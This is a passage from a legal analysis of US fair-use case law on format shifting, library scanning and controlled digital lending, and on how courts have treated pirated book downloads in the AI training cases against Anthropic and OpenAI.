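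The company called this a transformative space shift that spared people from carrying discs around. Judge Jed Rakoff of the Southern District of New York disagreed in *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. MP3.com, Inc.* (2000), writing that "space shift" was just another way of saying that MP3.com was retransmitting unauthorised copies in another medium. He thought that the service might be innovative, but that this didn't make it transformative.

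MP3.com also argued that its service could only help the record companies, since nobody could use it without buying the CD. Rakoff answered that any such benefit "in no way frees defendant to usurp a further market" that derives directly from reproducing the recordings. The record companies were already signing licences for online music, and he thought the law would have protected them even if they had not yet started.

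Unlike Anthropic, MP3.com played its copies to the public and used one purchased CD to serve any number of subscribers. But Rakoff gave no weight to MP3.com's argument that digital copies save people from storing and carrying physical ones, which is close to Alsup's point about shelf space.

A California trial judge would have to give more weight to the case of VidAngel, a film-filtering company. VidAngel bought DVDs and Blu-ray discs, kept them in a locked vault, broke the encryption on one disc for each title and copied the film to a computer. Customers then chose what to filter out, such as violence or swearing, and watched the film online.

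VidAngel tried to match each viewer to a disc. A customer "bought" a particular disc for $20, watched the film, and sold the disc back for the purchase price less $1 a night, or $2 for high definition. Nearly all customers (99.6%) sold their discs back, after an average of five hours. VidAngel had mailed only four discs to customers.

Disney and other studios sued, and the Ninth Circuit upheld an order stopping the service while the case continued. Hurwitz (2017), in *Disney Enterprises v. VidAngel*, wrote that someone who lawfully owns a copy may sell or otherwise dispose of it, but may not reproduce the work. He also found that moving the films from disc to a streaming format was not transformative, because people used both formats for entertainment. He repeated Rakoff's sentence about a further market, which the Ninth Circuit had already quoted in *Napster*. *MP3.com* is only a trial court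 decision, but the Ninth Circuit has made its reasoning on this point part of the law in California.

Applied to books, the Ninth Circuit's sentence would mean that buying a used paperback does not give Anthropic the right to take the e-book market for itself. Alsup relied on Kirtsaeng to conclude the opposite. But the e-book market depends on making copies, as the online music market did, so the Ninth Circuit's sentence seems to fit better.

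VidAngel argued that it was space-shifting and cited Diamond. Hurwitz answered that Diamond concerned the 1992 Act and that reported decisions "unanimously reject the view that space-shifting is fair use". He also cited the Copyright Office's 2015 conclusion that fair use "does not sanction broad-based space-shifting or format-shifting", whereas Alsup approved format-shifting.

Alsup could have distinguished the case on several grounds:

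- VidAngel sent its copies to paying customers, while Anthropic kept its scans.
- VidAngel kept the discs.
- The Ninth Circuit was reviewing a preliminary order, so it asked only whether the trial judge had applied the right law without clear errors of fact.
- VidAngel broke the encryption on the discs, which a separate statute forbids. Printed books have no encryption.

Hurwitz also did not need his broad statement about space-shifting to decide the case. Even if space-shifting could be fair use, he wrote, VidAngel's service was not "personal and non-commercial". Project DISCO thought he should have stopped there, instead of casting doubt on people who copy their own discs for their own use. A later judge could set the broad statement aside as unnecessary to the decision, but Anthropic's scanning wasn't personal and non-commercial either.

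The Central District of California, where the case began, granted the studios summary judgment on liability after a hearing in January 2019.

I think VidAngel's defeat is consistent with Anthropic's victory because VidAngel was supplying films to the public. But Alsup never drew that distinction, so an author who wanted to challenge his reasoning in the Ninth Circuit could start with what that court said in VidAngel.

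### Does destroying the original excuse the copy?

Alsup put great weight on the fact that Anthropic threw the paper away. The Second Circuit considered a similar argument in ReDigi. ReDigi was founded in 2009 as a marketplace for second-hand music files from Apple's iTunes store. Moving a file normally means copying it, so ReDigi built a system that cut the file into blocks of about 4,000 bytes, copied each block and deleted the seller's version before sending the copy on. The company compared the file to a train leaving one station and arriving at another. It argued that it had made no reproduction because the seller's and buyer's parts never added up to more than one file.

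Leval disagreed because storing the file on ReDigi's server created a new copy in a new physical place. He wrote that the court could not ignore the statute just because the copier tried to offset the new copy by "the counterbalancing destruction" of the old one. The new copy infringed unless fair use excused it. ReDigi also could not stop sellers from keeping duplicates on other devices.

Anthropic's case is stronger on the facts because it did destroy the originals, but it is no stronger on the legal point. Alsup's ruling is consistent with Leval's because both judges treated the new file as a copy that needed a fair use defence.

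Leval then rejected ReDigi's fair use defence because ReDigi ran a resale market that competed with the record companies. The deletions played no part in that analysis. A used music file sounds as good as a new one, so buyers had no reason to pay more for a new one. Anthropic didn't sell its scans, and by destroying used books it took copies off the second-hand market.

Some passages in ReDigi help Anthropic. Leval criticised ReDigi for failing to deliver music "in more convenient and usable form to one who has acquired an entitlement" to it, and Anthropic did roughly that for itself with books. In a footnote, he said that a copy made only to store a user's purchased music on ReDigi's server would probably be fair use, for the same reason as the taping in Sony. This is probably the best appellate support for Alsup's ruling, but he didn't cite it.

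ReDigi also addresses a technical problem with counting copies. Hurwitz cited an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that loading a file from storage into a computer's working memory counts as copying. By that standard, an engineer who opens a scan makes another copy, so Anthropic would no longer have just one. Leval wrote that he would be reluctant to find infringement in the innocuous copies that computers can't avoid making, as long as the purpose is not to compete with the copyright owner. A court that followed Alsup would need a similar answer.

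A group of copyright law professors supported ReDigi, arguing for "technological neutrality", the principle that buyers of digital works should have the same freedom as buyers of physical ones. Leval replied that Congress had fixed the terms of first sale and that only Congress could change them. *ReDigi and the Path Forward for Digital Exhaustion*, on copyright scholar Aaron Perzanowski's website, perzanow.ski, called the decision "an undeniable win" for copyright holders worried about competition from resale.

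Alsup's conclusion that the law should treat the PDF as if it were the purchased book sounds a lot like technological neutrality. But he reached it through fair use, which Leval called the leading example of a rule Congress left the courts to develop. ReDigi therefore rules out first sale as a basis for Alsup's result but leaves fair use available.

### Does a scan have a new purpose?

The main objection to the ruling is that people read a scanned book for the same reasons as a paper one, so the scan has no new purpose and isn't transformative. *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) strengthened this objection. Warhol's portrait of Prince looked different from Goldsmith's photograph, but both could illustrate a magazine story about Prince. The foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine, and Goldsmith also licensed her photographs of Prince to magazines. The Supreme Court held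 that when a copy shares the original's purpose and is used commercially, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification.

Anthropic bought books and scanned them for the same purpose, a research library where its staff could open them. If Warhol's new style did not give his portrait a different purpose, it is hard to see how making a text smaller and searchable does. Publishers already sell such a version, as an e-book. The appeals court in Texaco made a similar point. According to the extract in *What is the test for "transformative use" under the Fair Use Act?*, a guide from the legal research company Alexi, an untransformed duplicate has little or no value beyond that of the original.

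Alsup's own reasoning adds to the difficulty. He said that the scan should count as the purchased book, which suggests that the two do the same job. He also held that building the same general-purpose library from pirated copies was not a transformative use. The scans were in that library for the same reasons as the pirated files, though he would presumably say that he was judging only the change of format for the purchased books.

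The Authors Guild bases its version of the objection on *ReDigi* and on *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, in which the Second Circuit ruled against the lending of scanned books. This overstates the holding in *ReDigi*, because the company moved a music file from one computer to another without changing its format. *MP3.com* and *VidAngel* support the Guild's view better.

The best reply is that courts compare purposes to find out whether a copy replaces something the copyright owner is entitled to sell. A buyer who turns one book into one file still has one copy. The file gives access to nobody who could not have read the paperback, and the author has already made the only sale that copyright guarantees. The companies that lost all went further. Napster's users and VidAngel supplied works to outsiders, MP3.com streamed its copies to subscribers, ReDigi ran a resale marketplace, and Texaco gave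 each scientist a separate copy. On this view, the buyer's existing right to keep and use the book is the "other justification" that the Supreme Court asked for in Warhol.

The reply explains the results of the earlier cases well. Its weakness is that it assumes the buyer gets only what they paid for. Anthropic paid for a paperback and got a copy that never wears out and that many readers can search and open at once. Alsup accepted that Anthropic would otherwise have bought some digital copies. The reply's success depends on whether those advantages belong to the owner of the book or the owner of the copyright, and none of the earlier cases answers that for a copy that stays with the buyer.

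A judge could also uphold the scanning without calling it transformative, as the Second Circuit did with HathiTrust's copies for disabled readers. But Anthropic would then have a harder case. Saving a company shelf space is a weaker justification than helping blind people read, and in VidAngel the Ninth Circuit let the trial judge presume market harm because the copying was commercial and not transformative. Alsup's ruling therefore depends a good deal on his calling the scanning transformative.

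### Which courts must follow these cases?

Federal trial judges in California must follow the Ninth Circuit, and those in New York must follow the Second Circuit. The trial rulings in Texaco and MP3.com don't bind judges in either state.

| Case | What the copier did | Result | Binds courts in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sony (1984) | Taped television at home to watch later | Fair use | Both states |
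| Diamond (1999) | Sold a player that copied music from a user's computer | Lawful under the 1992 Act, with no fair use ruling | California |
| Napster (2001) | Ran a service for swapping music files | Not fair use | California |
| VidAngel (2017) | Copied purchased discs and streamed filtered films | Fair use defence unlikely to succeed | California |
| Texaco, appeal (1994) | Photocopied journal articles for many scientists | Not fair use | New York |
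| HathiTrust (2014) | Scanned library books for search and disabled readers | Fair use, with preservation undecided | New York |
| Google Books (2015) | Scanned library books for search and short extracts | Fair use | New York |
| ReDigi (2018) | Moved music files for resale and deleted the originals | Not fair use | New York |
| Texaco, trial (1992) | Photocopied the same articles | Not fair use | Neither |
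| MP3.com (2000) | Copied purchased CDs and streamed them to subscribers | Not fair use | Neither |

Warhol and Kirtsaeng are Supreme Court decisions, so they bind courts in both states.

Apart from Sony, the cases Alsup relied on for storage and search come from New York and were not binding on him. The most relevant decision from his own appeals court was VidAngel. A California judge who wants to follow him must explain why VidAngel doesn't apply, most likely by noting that Anthropic did not share its copies.

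A New York judge could cite more favourable language, including Leval's footnote on cloud storage and the newer reading of Sony. But that judge would also have to follow the Internet Archive decision, in which the Second Circuit considered scanned books directly.

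## May a library lend out the books it has scanned?

A library may not lend out its scans of a copyrighted book without permission, at least if the publisher already offers an e-book and the library is in New York, Connecticut or Vermont. The leading case is *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided on 4 September 2024. Four publishers had sued the Internet Archive, a nonprofit, for scanning print books and lending the scans online for free. The court found that all four fair use factors favoured the publishers. Alsup did not cite the decision in his Bartz order nine months later.

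### How the Internet Archive lent books

The Archive began its "Free Digital Library" in 2011. It got most of its print books through Better World Books, a second-hand bookseller, and a nonprofit called the Open Library of Richmond, which owned them. After the Archive scanned a book, the paper copy went into a shipping container, where nobody could borrow it. Anyone with a free account could borrow up to ten scans at a time for up to 14 days each. They could read a scan in a web browser or download an encrypted file that stopped working when the loan ended.

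At first the Archive lent each title to no more people at once than it had print copies in storage. In 2018 it began to count other libraries' copies too. Each partner library sent the Archive a list of print books that it kept but did not lend, and the Archive allowed one more loan at a time for each listed title it had scanned. Sixty-two libraries had joined by December 2021. The service had 5.9 million users, who borrowed about 70,000 books a day from a stock of more than 3.2 million copyrighted titles and editions.

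On 24 March 2020, with schools and libraries closed by the pandemic, the Archive lifted its limit and let up to 10,000 people borrow the same scan at once. It called this the National Emergency Library. Hachette, HarperCollins, Penguin Random House and Wiley sued on 1 June, and the Archive restored the limit on 16 June. The suit covered 127 books, including *The Catcher in the Rye* and *Wind Power for Dummies*. According to Publishers Weekly's *Internet Archive Copyright Case Ends Without Supreme Court Review* (2024), these were a sample of more than 33,000 of the four publishers' works in the collection. Publishers had complained about the lending for years, but a lawsuit did not look imminent until the Archive lifted the limit.

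All 127 books were on sale as e-books, which libraries could license. A library can lend a print book until it falls apart, but an e-book licence usually runs out. Hachette's lasted two years, and one type of HarperCollins licence covered 26 loans. The Archive offered libraries a way around these limits, and one of its presentations was subtitled "Or, You Don't Have to Buy it Again!"

### The theory of controlled digital lending

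The Archive described its normal practice as controlled digital lending. Bailey, Courtney and colleagues, in *Position Statement on Controlled Digital Lending by Libraries*, set out what librarians and lawyers who supported the idea meant by it. (Lila Bailey was the Archive's own policy counsel.) They gave six conditions:

- The library acquired the print book lawfully.
- It owns the book, and does not merely license it.
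- It never has more copies in circulation, print and digital together, than the number of print copies it owns.
- It lends each scan to one person at a time.
- It sets a loan period like that of a print loan.
- It uses technical locks to stop borrowers from copying the file or passing it on.

A library that owns three print copies of a novel could therefore lend no more than three at a time, whether printed or scanned.

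First sale doesn't by itself allow a library to lend its scans, because a scan is a new copy. In *A White Paper on Controlled Digital Lending of Library Books*, Hansen and Courtney argued that fair use could allow it. They reasoned that Congress already lets a library lend a book it owns without paying the author again, and that lending one scan while the paper copy stays on the shelf has much the same economic effect. A court should therefore, in their view, treat the purpose as one that Congress favours. They pointed out that the Second Circuit reasoned similarly in HathiTrust when it relied partly on disability statutes to approve giving scans to people who could not read print.

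Under the theory, the publisher had already been paid for every copy in circulation, and any sale it lost to a digital loan was one it could have lost to a print loan. Hansen and Courtney thought the case for fair use was among the strongest for mid-twentieth-century books that nobody sells in digital form.

Bailey and colleagues thought the noncommercial and socially useful purpose of this kind of lending would be enough, and they did not claim that the lending was transformative. The Archive argued in court that its lending was transformative, and the judges noticed that its arguments on the third and fourth factors depended on that claim.

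The Archive's lending was not an ideal test of the theory, because the emergency library broke the one-reader rule and the partner scheme relied on books that the Archive did not own and could not keep off other libraries' shelves. But the Second Circuit decided the case on whether lending one scan for each print copy was fair use, not on those problems. It added in a footnote that the result would be much the same if the Archive lent only scans of its own books.

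### Why lending a scan was not transformative

Judge John Koeltl of the Southern District of New York ruled for the publishers in March 2023. The three appeal judges unanimously upheld his ruling in an opinion by Judge Beth Robinson.

She found the question of transformation "clear cut". The Archive's scans added no criticism of the books or information about them. They had the same purpose as the originals, "making authors' works available to read", and the Archive meant people to use them in place of the originals.

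The Archive said it was relying on the more convenient lending that scanning made possible, not on the change of format alone. It cited the Second Circuit's newer reading of *Sony*, about delivering works more efficiently to people already entitled to them. It argued that the person borrowing a scan was the one person who could have borrowed the paper copy.

The Second Circuit distinguished the Archive's lending from home taping in the 1980s on two grounds. Home taping let people do something that broadcasters did not offer, whereas the publishers already sold e-books that were just as convenient as the Archive's scans. Television companies had also invited viewers to watch their programmes free of charge, but the publishers had never invited anyone to read their books free from an unlicensed website. The Archive also pointed out that writers could link directly to a scanned book, but the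 court replied that helping with research does not by itself make a copy transformative.

This reasoning reflected a concern about derivative works. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court had warned that too loose an idea of transformative use would swallow the author's right to make derivative works. A transformative use must therefore change a work by more than an adaptation does. Robinson wrote that changing a work's medium is a derivative use, and called turning a novel into an e-book a "paradigmatic" example. The one-to-one limit did not change that conclusion.

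### Nonprofit status

Koeltl had found the lending commercial because the Archive asked for donations on its website and received a share of the sale when a reader bought a used copy through its link to Better World Books. The Second Circuit disagreed, because the Archive charged nothing for loans, its "Donate" link appeared on nearly every page of the site, and the connection between the copying and the income was too weak. The court said that if asking for donations made a use commercial, nonprofits would struggle to raise money while relying on fair use.

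*Appeals Court Rules in Internet Archive Controlled Digital Lending Case*, an analysis from Boston College's library, counted this as a silver lining. But the court treated transformation as the central question under the first factor, so the Archive's noncommercial use still lost because it was not transformative. That undercut Bailey and colleagues' hope that a good purpose would be enough. The court did not rule this out entirely, because it repeated that fair use does not absolutely require transformation, and HathiTrust's service for disabled readers had qualified as fair use without being transformative.

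The court needed less argument for the second and third factors. On the second, it said that even the non-fiction books contained original writing, since the author of a guide to wind power chooses how to explain it. On the third, the amount copied, it looked at how much the public could see. Google and the HathiTrust libraries had scanned whole books but had not let the general public read them, whereas the Archive showed every page.

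### The e-book licensing market

The Archive had to prove that its lending did not harm the market for the books, which the court defined to include every format. The Archive relied on two expert witnesses.

Rasmus Jørgensen examined demand for the publishers' copies after the emergency library closed in June 2020. He reasoned that demand should have risen if people had been borrowing from the Archive instead of paying publishers. Instead, library loans through OverDrive, the main e-book distributor in the case, declined, and Hachette's sales of the books dropped by 21% in print and 29% as e-books. The court was not persuaded, because the pandemic surge in e-book reading was fading that summer as public places reopened, and Jørgensen had no model to separate that effect from the effect of the closure.

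Imke Reimers found no statistically significant harm to the books' Amazon sales rankings, but the rankings covered only print editions and don't measure revenue.

The publishers offered no data of their own, but the court held that they didn't need any because the burden was on the Archive. It inferred harm from the obvious fact that a free copy competes with a paid one. Libraries were already paying for e-book licences, so the publishers were losing fees in an existing market. The Archive had tried to buy permanent e-book copies and the publishers had refused, but the court said that failing to reach a deal did not give the Archive a right to copy.

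In *Copyright, eBooks, and the Future of Digital Lending*, the law professor Mary LaFrance objects that neither court tried to measure the harm or the public benefit. A reader who cannot borrow a scan may borrow the paperback from a local library, which also earns the author nothing. If a library sets aside a print copy for each scan it lends, LaFrance argues, the first-sale doctrine already permits any effect on print sales.

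This is a good answer on print sales but a weaker one on lost licence fees, because many libraries pay for e-books and the Archive advertised its scans as a way to stop paying. LaFrance accepts that libraries face "at best, an uphill battle" on fair use, although a future court could weigh the harm differently.

### How the case ended

The Archive had until 3 December 2024 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case but decided not to. The Internet Archive (2024) said it would keep to an agreement to stop lending books at the request of members of the publishers' trade association.

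Before the appeal, the two sides negotiated a consent judgment that included a permanent injunction and a confidential payment. According to the Association of American Publishers' *AAP Celebrates Final Victory in Infringement Case Against Internet Archive* (2024), the payment would "substantially" cover the legal costs of the association, which had funded the suit.

The injunction applies only to books that the publishers offer in electronic form. Koeltl had considered only those, and he thought his conclusion on the market factor might be different for a book available only in print.

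Record companies had brought a similar suit over the Archive's digital copies of 78 rpm discs. The two sides agreed to settle in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony, Universal Music Settle Internet Archive Copyright Suit* (2025).

### Comparison with the Bartz order

| | Internet Archive | Anthropic's scans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owned the print copy? | A partner nonprofit or another library | Anthropic |
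| Was the print copy kept? | Yes, in a container or on a partner's shelves | No |
| Who could read the scan? | Anyone with a free account, one reader per print copy except in spring 2020 | Anthropic's staff |
| Was the use commercial? | No | Yes |
| Which market was affected? | The books in every format, especially e-book licences for libraries | Digital copies that Anthropic would otherwise have bought |
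| Was the format change transformative? | No | Yes |
| Result | Not fair use | Fair use |

A judge could reconcile the two results by noting that only the Archive lent its scans. The Second Circuit asked whether a nonprofit may scan whole books and distribute them, so it did not have to decide whether scanning alone was fair. The third factor went against the Archive because the public could read whole books, and the fourth because readers and libraries got a free alternative to licensed e-books. Neither problem arises with a file that only Anthropic's engineers can open. *We’re Still Fighting for Fair Use*, a response from the library advocacy group Library Futures, also suggests that the court saw digital lending as distinct from format shifting.

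But the court's reasoning on the first factor does not depend on lending. It said that digitising a printed work is not transformative, whoever reads the result. Both rulings rely on the same appeal decision, *Texaco*. Alsup quoted its remark about less bulky articles, and Robinson quoted a passage four pages later that describes photocopying as changing only "the material object" that carries the text.

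Most of Alsup's other reasons would also be hard to defend in New York. He stressed that one copy had replaced another. The Archive had also matched its scans to print copies, but the Second Circuit gave that no weight, citing *ReDigi* to show that destroying an old copy does not cancel out making a new one. Alsup valued the convenience of a digital file, but publishers already sell that convenience in e-books. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* conceded the derivative work claim, which would be much stronger in the Second Circuit because that court calls an e-book a standard example of a derivative work.

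The market factor might be the hardest for Anthropic, which scanned its print books instead of buying them again in digital form. Alsup assumed that the scanning cost the authors digital sales, but did not count those sales against the company. The Second Circuit counts lost sales in any format and requires the copier to prove that there was no harm, which Anthropic could not do on Alsup's assumption.

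So the Archive lent its scans and Anthropic did not, which can explain why the Archive lost and Anthropic won, but that difference does not make Alsup's reasoning valid in the Second Circuit. A business there that scanned its books so that staff could read them on screen would probably lose. Its best argument would be that scanning made the books searchable, since the court reaffirmed that Google and HathiTrust could scan whole books for that purpose. Leval's footnote on cloud storage would help less, because it concerned people who had bought digital files rather than print books.

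### What ordinary libraries can still do

Section 108 of the Copyright Act lets libraries and archives make a few copies for particular purposes. If a published book is damaged, deteriorating, lost or stolen, a library may make up to three replacement copies, but only if it can't find an unused copy at a fair price after a reasonable effort. The replacements can be digital, but the public may use digital copies only on the library's premises. A library may also copy its unpublished material for preservation, with the same limit on digital copies.

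During the last 20 years of a book's copyright, Section 108 also lets a library distribute digital copies for research if the book is no longer in normal commercial use and nobody can get a copy at a reasonable price. This currently covers books from roughly the 1930s and 1940s that are still in copyright.

These permissions apply only to libraries that copy without commercial aims and open their collections to the public or to outside researchers. Anthropic's library would not qualify. The Archive didn't benefit much either, because the Second Circuit said that permission to make a small number of copies does not justify making and distributing copies "en masse".

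Section 108 of the Copyright Act does not limit fair use, so libraries can still rely on *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* to make scanned books searchable and to provide them to readers who cannot read print. The court in that case did not decide whether copies made for preservation are fair use.

It is unclear whether libraries may lend scans of books that have no e-book edition. The Second Circuit limited its conclusion about the Archive's own scans to books that are "commercially available" in electronic form. But it also defined the market without regard to format and treated every scan as a derivative use. Boston College found it hard to see how, on that reasoning, a library could lend any scan without permission. It suggested asking for permission, since small publishers without the staff to digitise their old titles might let libraries do it.

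The Bartz order supports changing a book's format, but not lending the scan. A library relying on it would have to destroy the paper copy and keep the file away from outsiders. A law firm might accept those terms, but they make little sense for a public library, because its readers are outsiders and many libraries exist partly to preserve paper books.

### What libraries and publishers have said since

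The Internet Archive's *A Win for Fair Use Is a Win for Libraries* (2025) welcomed Alsup's ruling and praised him for recognising format shifting, but warned that his emphasis on destroying the originals could be harmful if courts applied it broadly to libraries and archives. It did not discuss how the ruling fits with the Archive's own defeat, which one reader asked about in the comments.

At a July panel held by the Association of Research Libraries (2025), Jonathan Band, a lawyer who advises research libraries, said the analysis in the Bartz order would probably be very different for noncommercial users such as university scientists. He may be right about research, but the Archive's case shows that nonprofit status counts for little when the copy serves the same purpose as the original.

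Publishers have read the Second Circuit's ruling broadly. Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, said it left no room to argue that controlled digital lending is anything but infringement, "whether performed by commercial or noncommercial actors". The association also expected the ruling to influence cases about artificial intelligence. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, also connected the ruling to those cases in *Second Circuit Rejects Internet Archive's Controlled Digital Lending Scheme*. The Authors Guild, in its criticism of Alsup, adds that the Copyright Act deliberately lets authors sell print, electronic and audio rights separately.

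Some libraries have turned to legislation to get better terms for e-books. Maryland passed a law in 2021 that required publishers to license e-books to public libraries on reasonable terms, but a federal court blocked it because it conflicted with federal copyright law. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, which the governor vetoed. LaFrance expects most such state laws to fail for the same reason, and wants Congress to give nonprofit libraries either a new copyright exception or a compulsory licence. Either would let them lend e-books on reasonable terms without the publisher's consent.

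## What changes when the copies come from pirate sites?

Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against Anthropic on the pirated copies because it had never paid for them and had no right to keep them in any format. Unlike a buyer who scans a paperback and so changes the form of a book they own, someone who downloads the book from a pirate site gets it for free. Alsup found that all four fair use factors weighed against such downloading.

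### Seven million files

In January or February 2021, Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of the plain text of 196,640 books that he knew had been compiled from unauthorised copies. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million more files from Library Genesis (LibGen). He used BitTorrent, which lets people copy files from one another's computers, because the authorities were closing pirate sites that ran from a central server.

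The last source was the Pirate Library Mirror, or PiLiMi, a copy of the pirate site Z-Library, which the FBI shut down. When the mirror was ready, Mann told colleagues it was "just in time!", and one replied "zlibrary my beloved". PiLiMi offered seven million files, many of which Anthropic already had from LibGen, so engineers compared the two collections. In July 2022, Anthropic downloaded only the files it lacked, at least two million.

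The three collections overlapped. Anthropic's expert looked for 82 popular titles and found 65 in the first collection, 70 in the second and 78 in the third. Anthropic's estimate of its possible damages assumed about five million different works.

According to the class certification order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's models took a "performance hit" when the company stopped training on the pirated files, and it looked for books that would restore the "old-books quality". Its chief executive and head of training discussed what it would cost to buy everything in LibGen. Anthropic bought print books partly to replace the pirated collection with a lawful one.

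### Why every factor went against Anthropic

At the May 2025 hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take any textbook you want, because that would destroy academic publishing. Alsup used this argument against Anthropic and said it described the basic problem with the pirated library.

On the first factor, Alsup pointed to the files Anthropic had kept without any plan to train on them. He concluded that Anthropic had acquired the files to build a general-purpose library without paying, and that a free substitute for a paid library is not transformative. He cited Napster and *BMG Music v. Gonzalez* (2005), in which a woman who had downloaded songs argued unsuccessfully that she was sampling them before deciding what to buy.

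Anthropic planned to keep both its scans and its pirated files forever. Alsup did not hold keeping the scans against the company, because anyone may keep a book they have bought. Keeping the pirated files mattered because it undermined Anthropic's claim that it had taken them only for training.

The second factor went against Anthropic, as it had for the other copies, because the books were expressive works. On the third factor, Alsup reasoned that a company collecting every book it could find, in case some proved useful, had no purpose that could justify copying whole books, and that almost any unauthorised copying "would have been too much".

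On the market factor, he found that the pirated copies displaced demand for the authors' books "copy for copy". Anthropic offered three answers:

- Claude does not replace the books in their usual markets. Alsup replied that the pirated copies did.
- Some texts that Anthropic copied were not for sale. The authors' books were, and Anthropic later bought them.
- The loss of one sale was too small to count. Alsup asked instead what would happen if the law allowed everyone to do the same, and thought that it would destroy the publishing market.

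For the purposes of the motion, Anthropic accepted that it had acted in bad faith but argued that this could not settle the fair use question. Alsup agreed that the test was objective and said he had not based his decision on bad faith. Bad faith would have mattered at trial, since damages are higher for wilful infringement.

### Is the download a separate use?

Anthropic's main defence, which it also offered for the scans, was that training was its only use of the books and every earlier copy was a step towards it. A court that accepts this asks whether teaching a model to write is transformative, and treats the pirated file as part of the means. If the court instead sees acquiring and keeping a book as a separate use, the company has to explain why it should have the book for free. Alsup thought Anthropic had offered no reason beyond its "pocketbook and convenience".

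Judge Alsup's finding that Anthropic's pirated library was a separate use from training rests largely on the books the company kept but did not train on, which limits the ruling. If a company downloaded pirated novels, trained a model on all of them and deleted the files the same evening, it would have no leftover library, and a court would have to decide whether the download alone is enough to defeat fair use.

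Alsup doubted that any infringer could show that it needed to download a book from a pirate site when it could have bought it. He called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the copier used the file at once and then discarded it, but he added that he need not decide the case on that rule. In Senate testimony the next month, law professor Edward Lee (2025) disagreed with Alsup's view of pirated books and called it dicta, meaning remarks that were not necessary to the decision. Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court had meanwhile considered Meta's downloads in light of their purpose, which was AI training. *Training on Trial* (Bruni, 2026) examines this and other differences between the two rulings.

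The same dispute is now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing the combined copyright cases against OpenAI. OpenAI objected that the authors suing it had raised the downloads in breach of an order barring new claims, but the court let the claims stay (Berg, 2025, *OpenAI Can't Strike Authors' Pirated Book Download Claims*). In September 2026, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, arguing that its downloading was part of a single transformative use (OpenAI, 2026). In a competing motion, the authors argue that the LibGen downloads were a separate use that fails every fair use factor (Authors Guild, 2026).

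The U.S. government supports OpenAI on training, but according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it asks the court in its brief to treat the acquisition of the books as a separate issue. That position is closer to Alsup's than to OpenAI's. Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* also calls lawful acquisition a separate risk for developers. Stein set a deadline of 6 November 2026 for the last written arguments, but no hearing date.

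### Cases about copies made along the way

Anthropic relied on decisions that excused copying the public never saw. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade copied the code of Sega's games to learn what its own games needed to run on Sega's console. Anthropic argued that the Ninth Circuit had considered only this ultimate use. Alsup replied that the court had examined every copy, and had reached one result for all of them because Accolade had a single purpose. The Ninth Circuit had also reaffirmed that an intermediate copy can infringe even if the finished product does not.

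Accolade had bought its game cartridges. Connectix, which copied Sony's PlayStation software to study it and make a compatible product, had reportedly bought its copy too (*Sony v. Connectix*, 2000). Alsup accepted that the courts in these cases were generous about the extra copies engineers make while working, such as those a computer creates when it restarts. The Ninth Circuit had not wanted to put an "artificial hurdle" in the way of a fair use. But he saw nothing in either case that excused theft of the first copy, which would give a fair user an "artificial head start."

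Perfect 10 was more helpful to Anthropic. The Ninth Circuit allowed Google's thumbnails even though some of the photographs Google indexed were on websites that had pirated them, so an infringing source does not automatically defeat fair use. Alsup answered that Google had copied the pirated images incidentally while indexing the whole web, whereas for Anthropic "piracy was the point". The distinction is sound for LibGen, which Mann chose because it was full of books, but it would be harder to apply to a company that collects ordinary web pages and picks up some pirated chapters by accident.

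In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), the other search engine case, Arriba copied photographs at full size, made thumbnails from them and immediately deleted the large versions, whereas Anthropic kept the full text of every book.

In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), the Fourth Circuit allowed a plagiarism checker to store students' essays permanently. Alsup said in a footnote that Anthropic had mischaracterised the case. A plagiarism checker has to keep old essays because it compares new ones with them, and the students had agreed to terms when they submitted their work. A trained model can run without the books it was trained on. Anthropic later argued that it needed the books for its next model, but that doesn't explain why it kept the ones it had decided never to use.

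Some of these distinctions concern how Anthropic got the books, and others how long it kept them. A developer that promptly deleted its pirated files would be closer to Arriba, but unlike Accolade, it would not have started with a lawful copy.

Alsup also noted that the authors' books were easy to buy or borrow. He contrasted them with the training manual in *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), which critics of a cult quoted even though the cult gave it only to trainees who had signed confidentiality agreements. A developer that copied texts nobody could lawfully obtain would have a better argument than Anthropic did.

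### Does it matter that the copier knew?

In October 2026, two outside briefs in the OpenAI litigation took different positions on pirated sources. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, wrote one in support of neither side (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, 2026). Sag argues that getting training material from "unsavory sources" is "not a distinct use" and matters only under the fourth fair use factor, market harm. Sag accepts that lawful access may be relevant to that factor in appropriate circumstances, but the purpose of the use would still be training, which Sag considers highly transformative.

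Under this approach, a court would count a pirated book as a lost sale and weigh that loss against the value of the training. Alsup's finding that the files displaced sales would stand, but the four fair use factors would no longer all weigh against the company. The approach helps a company less with books it never trained on, because those copies have no transformative purpose to weigh against the lost sale. Anthropic might therefore have lost on much of its pirated library even if Alsup had accepted Sag's view.

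The Copyright Alliance, supporting the authors, argues that knowingly using pirated sources "should weigh heavily against fair use", whatever the market harm. It cites *NXIVM*, which binds Stein. The critics in that case knew the manual had reached them improperly. The Second Circuit counted this against them but still thought their use was probably fair, so the case supports giving such knowledge only a little weight.

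The Supreme Court has since expressed doubt that bad faith has any role in fair use, and Alsup thought that *Warhol* pointed the same way. Law professors who supported Meta in *Kadrey* argued that fair use is not a privilege "reserved for the well behaved", according to TorrentFreak's *Training AI Using ‘Pirated’ Content Can Be Fair Use, Law Professors Argue*. There is also a practical reason to leave knowledge out of the four factors, since the Copyright Act already punishes it through higher damages.

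According to Lowenstein Sandler's summary of its report on AI training, the Copyright Office treated the source of the material as one important fact among several. The Office also thought fair use unlikely when a developer copies expressive works from pirate sources to generate unrestricted content that competes with those works, especially if licences are reasonably available.

### Buying the books afterwards

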